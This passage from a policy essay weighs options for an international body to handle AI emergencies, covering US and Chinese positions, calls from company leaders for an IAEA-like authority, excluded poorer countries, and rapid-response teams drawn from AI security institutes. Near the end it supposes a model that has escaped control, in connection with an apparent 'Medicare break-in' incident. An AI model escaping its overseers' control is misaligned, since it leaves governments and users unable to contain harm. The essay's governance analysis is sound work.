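As of November 2026, the American government still opposes global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Its opposition extends to advisory bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But Washington has agreed to an alert channel with Beijing, so it seems to object less to sharing warnings than to letting an international body judge or direct American companies.

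China supports international coordination but, as of November, did not support slowing development. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025 and generally prefers to work through the UN. Beijing might therefore accept a body that shares warnings and helps poorer countries prepare. The World Internet Conference's report goes further by calling for joint suspensions, but the experts and companies that contributed to it do not commit the Chinese government to its recommendations.

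Several company leaders have asked for more than either government will accept. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also called for an equivalent of the IAEA.

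These statements require little of the companies while no such authority exists, and a rule that also bound their rivals could benefit them. Their agreements with each other are narrower. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Wilkinson and colleagues would like companies to settle their roles in a crisis in advance, but think the current competition makes this very difficult.

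Countries without a frontier developer worry about being left out. A World Internet Conference report cites UN figures showing that 118 of the 193 member states had joined none of seven major initiatives on AI governance, and only seven had joined all of them. In an emergency, a hospital in Nairobi could lose a model it relied on because of a decision Kenya had no part in. These countries also want more access to AI, so they may see a body that can withdraw models as a threat. According to the same report, a graphics processor, the main chip for AI work, can cost African buyers 10 to 30 times as much as buyers in rich countries, relative to average incomes.

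Middle powers have some bargaining power. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that they can offer neutral meeting places, cast deciding votes and control parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose regional crisis hubs and shared laboratories for examining incidents, which would give smaller states their own source of evidence.

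### Who should belong?

| Form | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Universal body | Every affected country has a voice | Slow unless members delegate decisions |
| Small club of allies | Existing trust and shared intelligence | Leaves out China |
| US–China core | Covers most frontier developers | The two rivals distrust each other; victims elsewhere have no seat |
| Network of AI security institutes | Technical skill and access to some models | No authority to give orders; leaves out China |

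The more members a body has, the harder it is for it to act quickly by consensus. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of agreeing to a measure within a day, independently of the others. Two members would both agree 90% of the time, ten would all agree about 60% of the time, and all 193 UN members would agree about once in 20,000 attempts. Real governments influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but a universal body would still have to let a director or a small council act for it. The failure of the Emergency Platform suggests that its members would be reluctant to do that.

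The United States and China could achieve a lot by themselves in a short suspension. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next country might take a couple of years. Both gaps are far longer than a two-week pause. Scher and colleagues need worldwide enforcement for the agreement they propose because it would halt development for several decades. Other countries become essential even for a short suspension once copies of a model are running on their computers.

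A group of allied countries would be easier to set up. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend starting with rapid-response teams drawn from the AI security institutes of countries that already share intelligence, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes. The teams would diagnose the problem, help to contain it and coordinate the response across borders. China would probably distrust their findings about a Chinese model, and the teams would have no right to examine one.

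The institutes' international network, which began in 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, is the most natural place for such teams. Its members include the United States, Britain, Australia and Kenya. A message about the Medicare break-in from the American institute to its Australian counterpart would at least have reached people who could understand it. But the network was set up for research and testing, and in December 2025 it dropped safety from its name in favour of measurement, evaluation and science. Without the formal crisis role that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, and the money to carry it out, its members could tell one another that a model had escaped but would have to ask someone else to stop it.
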